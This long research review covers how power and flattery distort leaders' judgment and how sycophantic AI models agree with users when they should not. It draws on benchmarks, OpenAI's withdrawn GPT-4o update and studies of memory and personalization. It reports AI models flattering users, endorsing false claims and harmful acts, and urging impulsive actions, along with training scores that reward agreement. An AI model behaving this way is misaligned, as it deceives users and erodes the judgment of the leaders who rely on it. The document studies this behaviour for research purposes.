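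*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which 254 adults estimated how much money was in three jars of coins. They then wrote about having power, lacking power or what they had eaten in the past three days. Afterwards they saw another person's estimates, which were correct to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully, the average weight on advice was 0.19 for those who had recalled power, 0.26 for the neutral group and 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking power. Because the neutral group behaved much like the powerless one, the effect seems to come from feeling powerful rather than from feeling powerless. The forehead and email experiments lacked this comparison with a neutral group.

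The effect is modest, though. If the chief executive forecasts $60 million and the adviser forecasts $40 million, giving the advice a weight of 0.26 would bring the chief executive's forecast down to $54.8 million, and a weight of 0.19 would bring it down to $56.2 million. Simple averaging would bring it down to $50 million. Most people already give advice too little weight, and in this experiment feeling powerful led people to give it somewhat less.

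See and colleagues think power makes people listen less mainly because it makes them more confident. Participants who had recalled power were more confident in their first estimates, although those estimates were no more accurate than other participants'. When the researchers statistically accounted for confidence, the effect of power shrank by about an eighth in this experiment and by about half in a later one. Confidence is probably part of the explanation, but perhaps not the largest part.

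The later experiment tested whether ignoring advice led to worse answers. In it, 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven American universities and then saw an earlier student's estimates, which could be wrong. As before, students who had recalled having power put less weight on the advice than those who had recalled lacking it (0.19 against 0.25). Their final answers were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the other group. This difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086), although the paper's abstract states without qualification that the students who recalled having power were less accurate.

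A more convincing comparison is with how well the students would have done by always averaging their own answers with the adviser's. The students who had recalled power did $1,542 worse than that, and the others did $498 worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feeling powerful made people waste good advice than that it made their final answers worse. Students who had recalled power overestimated their scores by 2.8 correct answers out of seven, but those who had recalled lacking it also overestimated theirs, by 2.1.

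### Do people with power ignore experts too?

*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found that feeling powerful led people to ignore even good advisers. In the first experiment, 107 students guessed the weights of three people from photographs. Those who had recalled having power completely ignored another person's estimate in 66 percent of their judgments, compared with 34 percent in a neutral group and 26 percent among those who had recalled lacking power.

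The researchers then told 199 new participants that their adviser had been either in the top 5 percent of an earlier group or average. Participants who had recalled lacking power ignored the top advisers on 7 percent of judgments and the average ones on 31 percent. Those who had recalled having power ignored the top advisers on 56 percent and the average ones on 53 percent, so the adviser's expertise made essentially no difference to them.

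Tost and colleagues argue that people who feel powerful see experts as rivals. Recalling power made participants more competitive with expert advisers but not with average ones. In a final experiment, the researchers led people who felt powerful to feel cooperative toward their advisers, and they again gave experts' advice more weight than novices'. If rivalry is the reason, leaders might take criticism more easily from an AI, but neither team tested this.

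One reason to be careful with these results is that similar experiments found effects of very different sizes. In another of Tost and colleagues' experiments, participants who had recalled having power gave advice a weight of 0.14, while those who had recalled lacking power gave advice a weight of 0.63. That gap of 0.49 is more than five times the 0.09 that See and colleagues found, though both experiments used jars of coins and the same kind of essay. Tost and colleagues paid participants for accuracy and recruited students rather than adults online, but these differences don't obviously explain so large a discrepancy.

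Francesca Gino, a co-author of the advice experiments, has also faced allegations of data falsification in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, an online project, invited all 143 of her co-authors to report where the data in their joint articles came from, and it publishes their answers without vetting them. None of this shows that anything is wrong with the advice experiments, but it does mean they need an independent replication before anyone relies on the size of the effects. See and colleagues' experiments, in which Gino had no part, are firmer evidence that feeling powerful reduces advice-taking. But they are few and fairly small, and two of them used the writing task that failed to change perspective-taking in Many Labs 3. There seems to be no replication of the advice experiments on the scale of Many Labs 3.

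### When the leader does the talking

Leaders can also miss out on advice because people don't offer it. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013), in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, argue that this can happen without any threats. A leader who feels powerful talks for more of the meeting. The others conclude that their views aren't wanted, so they share less of what they know, and the team performs worse because it has less information. The paper reports three laboratory studies that support this account.

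The effect appeared only when the leader held a formal position, such as head of the team. People who merely feel powerful may also try to dominate a conversation, but their colleagues interrupt them, whereas they tend to see it as part of an official leader's job and give way. At the pump maker, the analyst who had noticed the two large customers might come to the meeting intending to mention them and leave without getting a chance to speak. A measure of advice-taking would miss this problem, because the chief executive wouldn't have rejected any advice.

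Gino is a co-author here too, so these studies also need independent replication. Tost and colleagues cite some support from field research, in which teams with larger differences in power learned less, argued more over internal politics or performed worse. But they also cite evidence that hierarchy can motivate people and help them coordinate. The hierarchies in those teams weren't randomly assigned, so a team might have acquired a domineering boss because it was already struggling.

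Earlier research found that people with power paid more attention to those who could help them reach their goals. A leader who needs an analyst's numbers for tomorrow's presentation may listen to her closely. The risk of not listening is greater when the leader doesn't yet know that the analyst has something useful to say, which is usually the case with an unexpected objection.

### What happens in real workplaces?

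See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of them still in full-time jobs. Each person rated their own power at work, including their say over hiring and pay, and an average of four coworkers rated how open that person was to advice. Coworkers rated people with more power as slightly less open to advice, but the simple correlation was only -0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero. After the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person and whether they considered the person a good leader, the relationship was statistically significant but still small, at -0.12.

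These were mostly junior managers, with an average age of 28 and about seven direct reports each. The researchers used ratings from peers and team members but excluded those from supervisors and direct reports. The survey may have understated the problem, because a boss usually has to get along with peers but can often ignore a subordinate without immediate consequences. It may also have overstated the problem, because it couldn't show whether people with more power simply had better judgment.

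In the survey, coworkers tended to describe the same people as both open to advice and good leaders (a correlation of 0.57), which suggests that people don't simply expect strong leaders to ignore advice. Some of this correlation is probably a halo effect, in which people who like a colleague rate everything about them highly.

All of these measures of advice-taking require advice that differs from the person's own estimate. If the finance chief had also predicted $60 million, there would have been no gap between the chief executive's estimate and the advice, and the formula would have divided by zero. Tost and colleagues had to leave such cases out of their averages. The experiments can therefore suggest how people with power treat disagreement, but they provide little evidence about how agreement affects them.

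In See and colleagues' tuition experiment, both groups became more confident after they saw another student's estimates and could revise their own. Average confidence rose from 3.47 to 3.88 on a scale that ran to 7. A second look at the questions might have raised confidence by itself, since nobody revised their answers without seeing advice. But if hearing another opinion makes people more confident even when it differs from theirs, an adviser who nearly always agrees could plausibly make them even more confident.

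## What does flattery from other people do to leaders?

Human flattery is a closer precedent for an agreeable AI than the experiments on advice-taking, which reveal little about agreement. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) measured how exaggerated praise and exaggerated agreement affected the chief executives of American companies. Researchers now look for the same two behaviors in sycophantic AI.

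### Flattered executives and failing strategies

In January 2001, the researchers sent surveys to the chief executives of 1,350 randomly chosen public companies with more than $100 million in sales. They also surveyed directors and senior managers who dealt with those executives, many of them at other companies, and 3,135 replied. The researchers asked them how often in the past year they had complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight on a strategic issue. On average, they reported doing this 3.6 times, and voicing agreement 3.3 times without completely sharing the chief executive's view. The main analysis covers 451 chief executives, because the researchers dropped those who left within three years or for whom too few directors replied.

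Colleagues have reason to understate their own flattery, so the researchers compared their answers with the chief executives' recollections. The two matched very closely, perhaps too closely. The chief executives counted all compliments on their strategic insight, while the colleagues counted only exaggerated ones, so the counts should agree only if nearly every compliment was exaggerated.

To measure overconfidence, Park et al. asked chief executives to rate their own strategic judgment and leadership against those of their peers, then subtracted the average rating their colleagues gave them. This resembles overplacement, except that colleagues' opinions are used as the measure of true ability, so a brilliant strategist whom everyone underrated would count as overconfident. Chief executives who received more flattery had larger gaps between the two ratings, with a correlation of 0.24, so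 flattery accounted for about 6 percent of the variation. The difference lay in how the executives rated themselves, since colleagues rated heavily flattered chief executives about the same as the others. This counts against the explanation that colleagues who thought little of the boss both gave lower ratings and had to exaggerate more to flatter.

The researchers then looked at companies that were doing worse than their competitors. Over two years, they tracked changes in each company's debt, range of businesses, and spending on areas such as advertising, research and equipment. Poor results usually led to more change, but this effect was weaker when the chief executive was overconfident. Companies that changed more also tended to perform better afterwards, which suggests that keeping the old strategy was often a mistake.

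The flattered executives studied by Park and colleagues seem to have received bad news and explained it away. The researchers asked how often colleagues had passed on negative information about performance, competitors or the progress of the strategy, and found no significant relationship between flattery and the amount of bad news they passed on. One manager described praising a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period, without mentioning to him that the whole industry was recovering at the time. An AI could similarly list every weakness in a plan and still do harm by crediting its user with excellent judgment.

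Showing that flattery caused the overconfidence is harder, since vain executives may invite flattery. The results held when the researchers accounted for narcissism and, for the 313 chief executives with two years of answers, for overconfidence the year before. These checks make it less likely that flattery is merely a result of vanity. But flattery was not randomly assigned, and something the surveys didn't measure, such as a habit of punishing dissent, could produce flattery, overconfidence and stubbornness together.

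The study's most striking estimate, that a one standard deviation increase in flattery eventually made chief executives of poorly performing companies 64 percent more likely to be dismissed, deserves less weight. If the usual chance of dismissal were 10 percent, it would rise to about 16 percent. Flattery supposedly has this effect by making chief executives overconfident, so that they keep the same strategy and results stay poor. That is a very large effect for a process with so many steps, given that the correlation between flattery and overconfidence was only 0.24.

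### Inferring overconfidence from what executives do

In a 1997 study of 106 large acquisitions, Matthew Hayward and Donald Hambrick used public records to examine whether hubris in the buyer's chief executive helped explain why some buyers paid so much more than the target's market price. They used three signs of hubris: strong recent performance by the company, recent praise in the media, and high pay relative to other executives. All three were associated with higher premiums. The association was stronger when the board was less able to object because it had many company insiders or the chief executive chaired it. Shareholders also lost more when hubris and premiums were higher.

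*Toads and acquisitions* (Vermeulen, 2008) reports that each highly favorable article about a chief executive was associated with a 4.8 percent higher acquisition premium, or $48 million on a billion-dollar deal. Vermeulen, a former colleague of Hayward's, concludes that executives believe the flattering things people write about them.

Vanity may well lead chief executives to overpay for acquisitions, but the study can't establish that. A company on a winning streak attracts good press, pays its boss well and has money to spend, so it might pay high prices even under a modest chief executive. The shareholders' losses suggest that the prices were too high, but buyers can overpay for reasons other than vanity, such as a bidding war. Park et al. also found that chief executives with more press praise were slower to change a failing strategy, but the link disappeared once they accounted for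 flattery from colleagues. They suggest that chief executives respect other executives' opinions more than journalists'.

*Who Makes Acquisitions* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) looked at what executives did with their own money. Companies often give chief executives options to buy shares at a fixed price. Once the market price is well above that, a cautious executive would use the options and sell the shares, because her salary and reputation already depend on the same company. Some executives instead hold their options until just before they expire, which Malmendier and Tate took as a sign that these executives overestimate how well their company will do under their leadership.

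Among 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, these executives had 65 percent higher odds of making an acquisition than other chief executives. If another chief executive had a 10 percent chance in a given year, theirs would be about 15.5 percent. Investors also liked their deals less. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90 percent, compared with 0.12 percent for other chief executives. For a $10 billion company, that would be a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million.

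An executive might also hold options because she has inside knowledge that the shares will rise, or because she enjoys risk. Malmendier and Tate reply that these executives typically lost money by waiting, which is hard to reconcile with good inside knowledge. The executives also preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash and to buy companies in other industries, which doesn't fit easily with a love of risk. Malmendier and Tate also counted press articles that described each chief executive as "confident" or "optimistic", and those that used words such as "cautious" or "frugal". The press tended to call the option holders confident or optimistic.

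This is good evidence that overconfidence can be expensive, but it doesn't show where overconfidence comes from, because Malmendier and Tate didn't measure flattery. Hayward and Hambrick measured praise but treated it as a sign of hubris without measuring hubris separately. Only Park and colleagues measured both flattery and overconfidence, so the case that agreement distorts executives' judgment depends heavily on one study.

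### Rulers who stop hearing the truth

Autocrats can lose touch with reality even if they aren't vain. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have modeled how this happens to a rational dictator. Repression makes him safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls, since his successors may treat him as he treated his opponents. He therefore starts to value loyalty in his aides more and competence less. Less competent aides are worse at telling him what is going on, so he is more likely to choose a disastrous policy, and nobody who knows better can stop him.

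Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 points to the ruler. A capable minister decides correctly 90 percent of the time but has a 10 percent chance of overthrowing him. A loyal but mediocre minister decides correctly 60 percent of the time and has a 2 percent chance of overthrowing him. If being overthrown loses the ruler 20 points, the capable minister is worth 7 points on average and the mediocre one 5.6. If years of repression have raised that loss to 100 points, the capable minister is worth −1 and the mediocre one 4, so the ruler now prefers the mediocre minister, even though he is wrong four times as often.

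Egorov and Sonin offer their model as an explanation for decisions such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. The model can show that such a process is possible, but confirming that it happened in those cases requires historical evidence. The incentive is also much weaker for chief executives, who don't usually face prison or death when they lose their jobs.

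Unlike the flattered executives, who received bad news but didn't act on it, the ruler may never receive it, so he needs a source of information that doesn't depend on his aides. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, looks to autocrats like such a source. It seems to let them learn what their subjects think without the risks of open debate. But the data may already contain the regime's errors. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes the three researchers' warning that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

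A ruler might believe that farmers support his grain policy while his censors delete posts that criticize it. Software trained on the remaining posts would report that the farmers are content. The ruler would then extend the policy and the censors would delete the new complaints, so the next version of the software would report even stronger support. This could happen without anyone flattering him, if he forgot that his own censors had shaped the data.

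The essay by Farrell and colleagues, published shortly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, concerns systems that analyze a population rather than ones that talk to the ruler. A personalized chatbot could create a shorter feedback loop, in which a leader describes a situation as he sees it and receives a better-written version of his own view. But whether their argument holds depends on what data the system uses. Software that analyzed hospital admissions or satellite images of harvests might reveal a famine that frightened officials were hiding, if those officials didn't control the records and the ruler wanted to know.

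### How an AI differs from a human flatterer

Park and colleagues cite research in which people readily recognized flattery of others but were less suspicious of flattery aimed at themselves. Some flattery works even when its target suspects that it is insincere. Leaders might still trust an AI's praise more than a person's, because human flatterers usually want something, such as a promotion or a recommendation for a board seat, and an AI appears not to. But if leaders barely discount human flattery, this advantage is smaller than one might expect.

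The results for human flattery may not apply to AI, mainly because leaders may not give an AI the same credibility as a person. Park and colleagues argue that chief executives take praise from other senior executives seriously because they regard those executives as experts on strategy. An executive who sees an AI as a clever search engine might ignore its compliments, while one who sees it as her best strategist might take them more seriously than her colleagues'. Praise is also more convincing when it comes from several people, because the listener assumes that many others agree, but a leader may count many compliments from one AI as a single opinion.

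Human flattery also works partly by making people like the flatterer and feel they owe a favor. A chief executive may reward a flatterer with a job, such as finance chief, that someone else would do better. She can't appoint a chatbot to that job, so an AI is less likely to cause this kind of damage, although she might come to rely on it for the finance chief's work.

However, an AI can offer far more praise. Park and colleagues surveyed about 13 potential flatterers for each chief executive who replied. At 3.6 exaggerated compliments each, that comes to roughly one a week. An executive who asked an AI five questions a day would receive more than three a week if only one answer in ten contained an exaggerated compliment. Resentment also limits how much human flatterers offer. In the Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned*, Westphal, a co-author of the flattery study, describes managers who resent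 having to flatter a boss they think doesn't deserve it, and some of them criticize the boss to journalists. An AI has no such resentment, and it is available when a leader's colleagues are asleep.

Privacy could make AI flattery harder to correct. When a vice president praises a bad plan in a meeting, the finance chief can object, or warn the chief executive afterwards that the vice president praises every plan. Nobody else hears what an AI tells the chief executive in a private conversation. But people often flatter leaders in private too, and a conversation with an AI usually leaves a written record that she could show to someone else.

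An AI is also much easier to test for flattery than a person is. Flatterers can disguise praise as a request for advice, and a vice president who has praised a plan once will remember to praise it again. The pump maker's chief executive could open a new conversation with the AI's memory switched off, present the same acquisition as a competitor's idea, and see whether the AI still praises it.

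## How agreeable are current AI systems, and does personalization make them more so?

Researchers run similar tests on a larger scale by giving many AI models the same messages, with and without information about the user. To interpret the results, they have to distinguish sycophancy from justified agreement.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, labels the user's claim separately from the reply. A claim can be valid, partly valid, false, unsupported or contested among experts. Other labels cover moral and religious convictions, and experiences that nobody else can check. An AI judge then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The reply counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

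Three of the researchers checked the judge against their own labels for 299 replies, and it matched the majority label on 275. In the other 24 cases, the judge had flagged a reply that at least two of the three thought was fine, so the study's rates of inappropriate agreement are probably somewhat too high.

### How training can reward agreement

After a language model learns from a large amount of text, its developers usually train it further on feedback about its answers. The model writes several answers to a message, each answer gets a score, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The scores can come from people who compare answers, from another AI that applies written criteria, or from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If agreeable answers tend to score higher, the model becomes more agreeable, whether or not anyone wanted that.

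A common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three large datasets in which people compared answers. Among paid crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes by members of the public and 1.5 points in a dataset that sampled people from five countries.

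Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. That is a weak signal overall, but for false claims about morals or other people, the public voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country group slightly favored the less agreeable one. The researchers didn't train a model on any of these comparisons, so they can't say how much sycophancy such a preference would produce.

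AI judges can introduce sycophancy without any human preference for flattery. The Meta team didn't mention sycophancy when it asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for "social harmony" still favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the criteria for "user-centricity" favored answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". Such deference may be sensible when someone describes a headache, but a chief executive's situation includes a whole company, much of which she knows only from reports.

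The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 20 sets of criteria like these and with 20 sets that favored the opposite qualities. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the first group, 36.9 percent with the second, and 37.9 percent with a neutral judge. The researchers had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random shifted agreement in both directions. So a badly written set of criteria can make a model more sycophantic, but the effect was small and was tested on only one small model.

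### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of sycophancy from training is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account OpenAI published a week after the release, says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

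The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main score gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a score based on users' clicks gives the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the click score makes up 20 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it makes up 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though nobody decided to reward flattery and the main score still rates the candid answer higher.

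OpenAI also had warnings before the release from some of its expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, though none measured sycophancy specifically, and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and released the update. That approval was poor evidence about sycophancy, because a model that has learned to please people will do well on any measure of whether they are pleased. A chief executive would make the same mistake if she judged her advisers by how she felt after each meeting. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

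### How often do models agree when they shouldn't?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 test messages, to measure sycophancy in finished models. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the messages in the voices of 953 fictional people. Each message contains a claim that is false, disputed or impossible to verify, and makes disagreement socially awkward. In one, a student whose college application is due in three days asks whether their essay is on the right track. The essay is built around an unsupported statistic about student housing and mental health.

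The team sent the messages to 14 models, first with no information about the user and then with a one-paragraph profile of the fictional person. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Inappropriate agreement, no profile | With matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% |
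| GPT-4o Mini | 41% | 62% |
| Grok-4 | 42% | 47% |

Without a profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately about 22 percent of the time on average. The rates varied so much that some models were sycophantic and others hardly were, at least on this test. Newer models tended to do better than older ones from the same company. GPT-5.2 agreed inappropriately about a fifth as often as GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude models did best, but a Claude model had written the messages, which may have made the errors unusually easy for Claude models to spot.

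These rates may not apply to the models that leaders use now, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed how sycophantic they were.

A low score on a test like this doesn't guarantee candor in ordinary use. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophantic behavior in 9 percent of the conversations, rising to 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Questions on those subjects rarely have an answer that can be looked up, and neither do many of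 a leader's hardest questions, such as whether to trust a founder or whether a colleague is loyal.

Cheng and colleagues audited 11 AI models' responses about personal conduct and found that the models validated users' actions more often than people did.

### What a profile of the user adds

The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, which means about 29 of every 100 mistaken or doubtful claims would go unchallenged instead of 22. The rate rose in all 14 models, by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus but by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. It rose by the same amount whether the claim could do moderate or serious harm.

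Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran several comparisons to find the cause. A profile of somebody else made no clear difference (0.35 points), so the models weren't just reacting to having a profile. A long exchange about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, so length wasn't the cause either. A long, personal conversation raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the personal material came from a different person. Perhaps friendly, personal talk makes these models more agreeable toward whoever writes next.

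The profile also had less effect when a long conversation came between it and the question. With about 20,000 words in between, the total increase over no personalization was 2.4 points if the conversation was technical and 3.5 points if it was personal. These smaller figures may be more realistic than the headline figure of 7 points for a chief executive who has been talking to the same AI all afternoon.

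The effects in everyday use could be even smaller. The fictional people have unusually clear and consistent preferences, and the messages were tailored to them, so the researchers think their results overstate the real effects. But each model wrote only one reply. In a real conversation, a user who gets a reassuring answer might make a bolder claim next, and the test can't detect this.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, and each student sent 90 messages on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without a student's chat history, and an AI judge checked whether the advice contained any criticism of the person asking.

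With a memory profile distilled from the student's conversations, overly agreeable advice reportedly increased by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the full conversations. Llama 4 Scout showed none with the profile, but became 25 percent more agreeable with the full conversations and 15 percent more with invented conversations unrelated to the student. Personalization therefore often increases sycophancy, but not always, and its effect on the same model can depend on the form of personalization.

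The study also covered a subtler kind of agreement, in which a model explains a political topic from the user's point of view without openly endorsing it. The students rated how well the explanations reflected their views. The ratings rose only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them correctly for 71 percent of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 percent. A model might not need to infer a minister's politics, since her views are on the public record, so a briefing could lean toward those views without ever saying that she is right.

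### When memory keeps the mistake and loses the correction

OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments suggest that the effect depends largely on what the memory stores.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) introduced MIST, a test in which a simulated user expresses a misconception in one conversation and the model later gets a question on the same subject. They tested the model with no history, with the full transcript of the earlier conversation, and with short notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no history.

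On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 switched 1.1 percent of the time with the transcript and between 2.6 and 3.7 percent with the three memory systems. On moral questions, it switched 5.7 percent of the time with the transcript and between 18.1 and 41.2 percent with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6 percent of the time with the transcript and 40.2 percent with a memory system called Mem0. Unlike Jain and colleagues, Bensal and colleagues report the effect in all five of their models.

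The moral results may partly reflect a misunderstanding of the task. When a prompt includes a note about what the user considers right and then offers a choice between two actions, a model could reasonably answer by the user's standards. The science results are harder to explain that way, and the increase there was only about two points.

The researchers attribute the problem mainly to memory systems' tendency to record what the user said and omit what the assistant replied. Suppose the pump maker's chief executive remarks in March that business software customers almost never leave. The AI tells her that this depends heavily on the product, but the memory system stores only the note "User knows that software customers rarely leave." When she asks about the $400 million acquisition in June, the AI has a record of her mistake without its correction.

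Mem0 behaved much like this. On the moral questions, the model adopted the user's mistake 43.7 percent of the time if the assistant had originally supported it and 42.1 percent if the assistant had criticized it, so the criticism made almost no difference. With Zep, which seems to retain more of the assistant's side, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8 to 15.7 percent. Correction worked best when the simulated user admitted the error, which lowered the rate with Mem0 to 6.9 percent. But people with the contempt for advice that Owen and Davidson describe may never admit an error, so their assistant's memory would not contain this correction.

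The same systems also adopt users' correct beliefs. When the user had been right and the model wrong, memory led the model to the right answer on 38 to 43 percent of the science questions and over 70 percent of the moral ones. An AI that remembers what a chief executive knows about pumps may well give her better answers about pumps, but it can give equal weight to her mistakes about software.

Better memory design can remove much of the harm. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary that covered both sides of the conversation, the switching rate on the moral questions fell from 41.0 to 12.8 percent, and the model remembered other facts about as well as before. The researchers warn that their summaries would probably get worse as conversations accumulated.

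Other teams have found similar effects with different tests. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed one mistaken memory, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space, before a factual question. Accuracy fell in all three models tested, most of all in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56.1 to 40.2 percent. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) scored how well models resisted users' factual errors, with 100 meaning complete resistance. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with memory, depending on which of four methods was used. The study also found that models gave more than twice as much attention to the retrieved memories as to the question, after adjusting for length. Most of the models in that study are now old, but the mechanism is plausible for newer ones too.

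### Asserting and asking

A user's phrasing can also affect sycophancy, even if the AI knows nothing else about that person. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, none with a clear answer. They turned each into ten statements of the claim or its opposite. "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" became "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta", along with versions that began "I believe" or "I am convinced". AI judges scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

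Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Statements scored about 3.6 points higher out of 15, or 24 percent of the scale. Some of this gap is unavoidable because a question contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so the comparisons among statements are more informative. Replies were more sycophantic when the user professed a belief than when the user just stated the claim, and slightly more sycophantic still when the user professed a conviction. They were also more sycophantic when the belief was phrased as "I believe" rather than "the user believes".

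This matters for leaders because their work gets them used to asserting things. An analyst might ask an AI whether the software firm's customers are loyal. The chief executive is more likely to write that she is convinced they are and ask for a memo explaining this to the board. She could therefore get a more sycophantic answer than the analyst from the same AI. The experiments on power are consistent with this, since people became more confident after recalling having power. But Dubois and colleagues used invented messages, and executives may write to chatbots differently. Some may ask more questions in private than they would dare to in a meeting.

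SycoDrift offers some support, using claims that do need correcting. Its messages vary in how open the user seems to disagreement. When the user was defensive or treated the matter as settled, the 14 models agreed inappropriately 34.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 14.0 percent when the user invited criticism. This 20-point difference is nearly three times the effect of a matching profile. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 12.3 and 2.0 percent. The comparison is less controlled than the one in *Ask Don't Tell*, because the defensive and open users made different claims.

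Dubois and colleagues found that a model was less sycophantic when it rewrote the user's statement as a question before answering. This simple step worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The UK AI Security Institute, where the team works, cautions in its summary that the experiments used single messages on subjects without a correct answer, and that real conversations are messier.

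### Does the user's rank matter?

A chief executive's profile would normally include her job, and an AI might treat her claims differently because of it. The studies of personalization can't show whether this happens, since they used college students and fictional people.

SycoDrift comes closest. In 472 of its messages, the user applies pressure through social authority, meaning a claim to expertise or to the support of others. Two AI judges checked 30 of these messages, and both identified the appeal to authority in every one. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't break down their personalization results by type of pressure, and such a breakdown would be hard to interpret because many messages combine several types. Having expertise also differs from holding office, since a minister can outrank every expert in her department while knowing less than any of them.

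*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses wordings that separate some of these factors. In one, a professor who specializes in the subject insists on an answer. In another, the user suggests an answer but admits to almost always being wrong about such things. The two wordings differ in how reliable the source is and in whether the source is the user.

To test whether a user's rank affects how readily a model agrees, researchers could send it the same false claims many times and change only the user's job, from junior analyst to chief executive. They would need to include claims outside the executive's field, because some extra trust within it is reasonable. If a model corrects an analyst who says that software customers never leave, but accepts the same claim from the head of a pump company, the executive's expertise can't explain the difference.

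## Does agreeable AI advice worsen people's judgment?

Whether agreeable AI advice harms users depends on how they respond to it, which several teams have tested. Two large experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people more confident that they were right in a quarrel. In the other, a measurably sycophantic AI moved people away from their first instincts and made them slightly more accurate.

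### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 messages. The messages were requests for personal advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and descriptions of harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51 percent of the time. They endorsed the harmful acts 47 percent of the time.

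The 49 percent figure is probably a difference in percentage points. The researchers chose Reddit posts on which the human verdict had gone against the poster, so the human rate there was zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rates for advice requests and harmful acts count only the replies that clearly affirmed or rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests did either, so a model that gave mostly neutral replies could still have a high rate.

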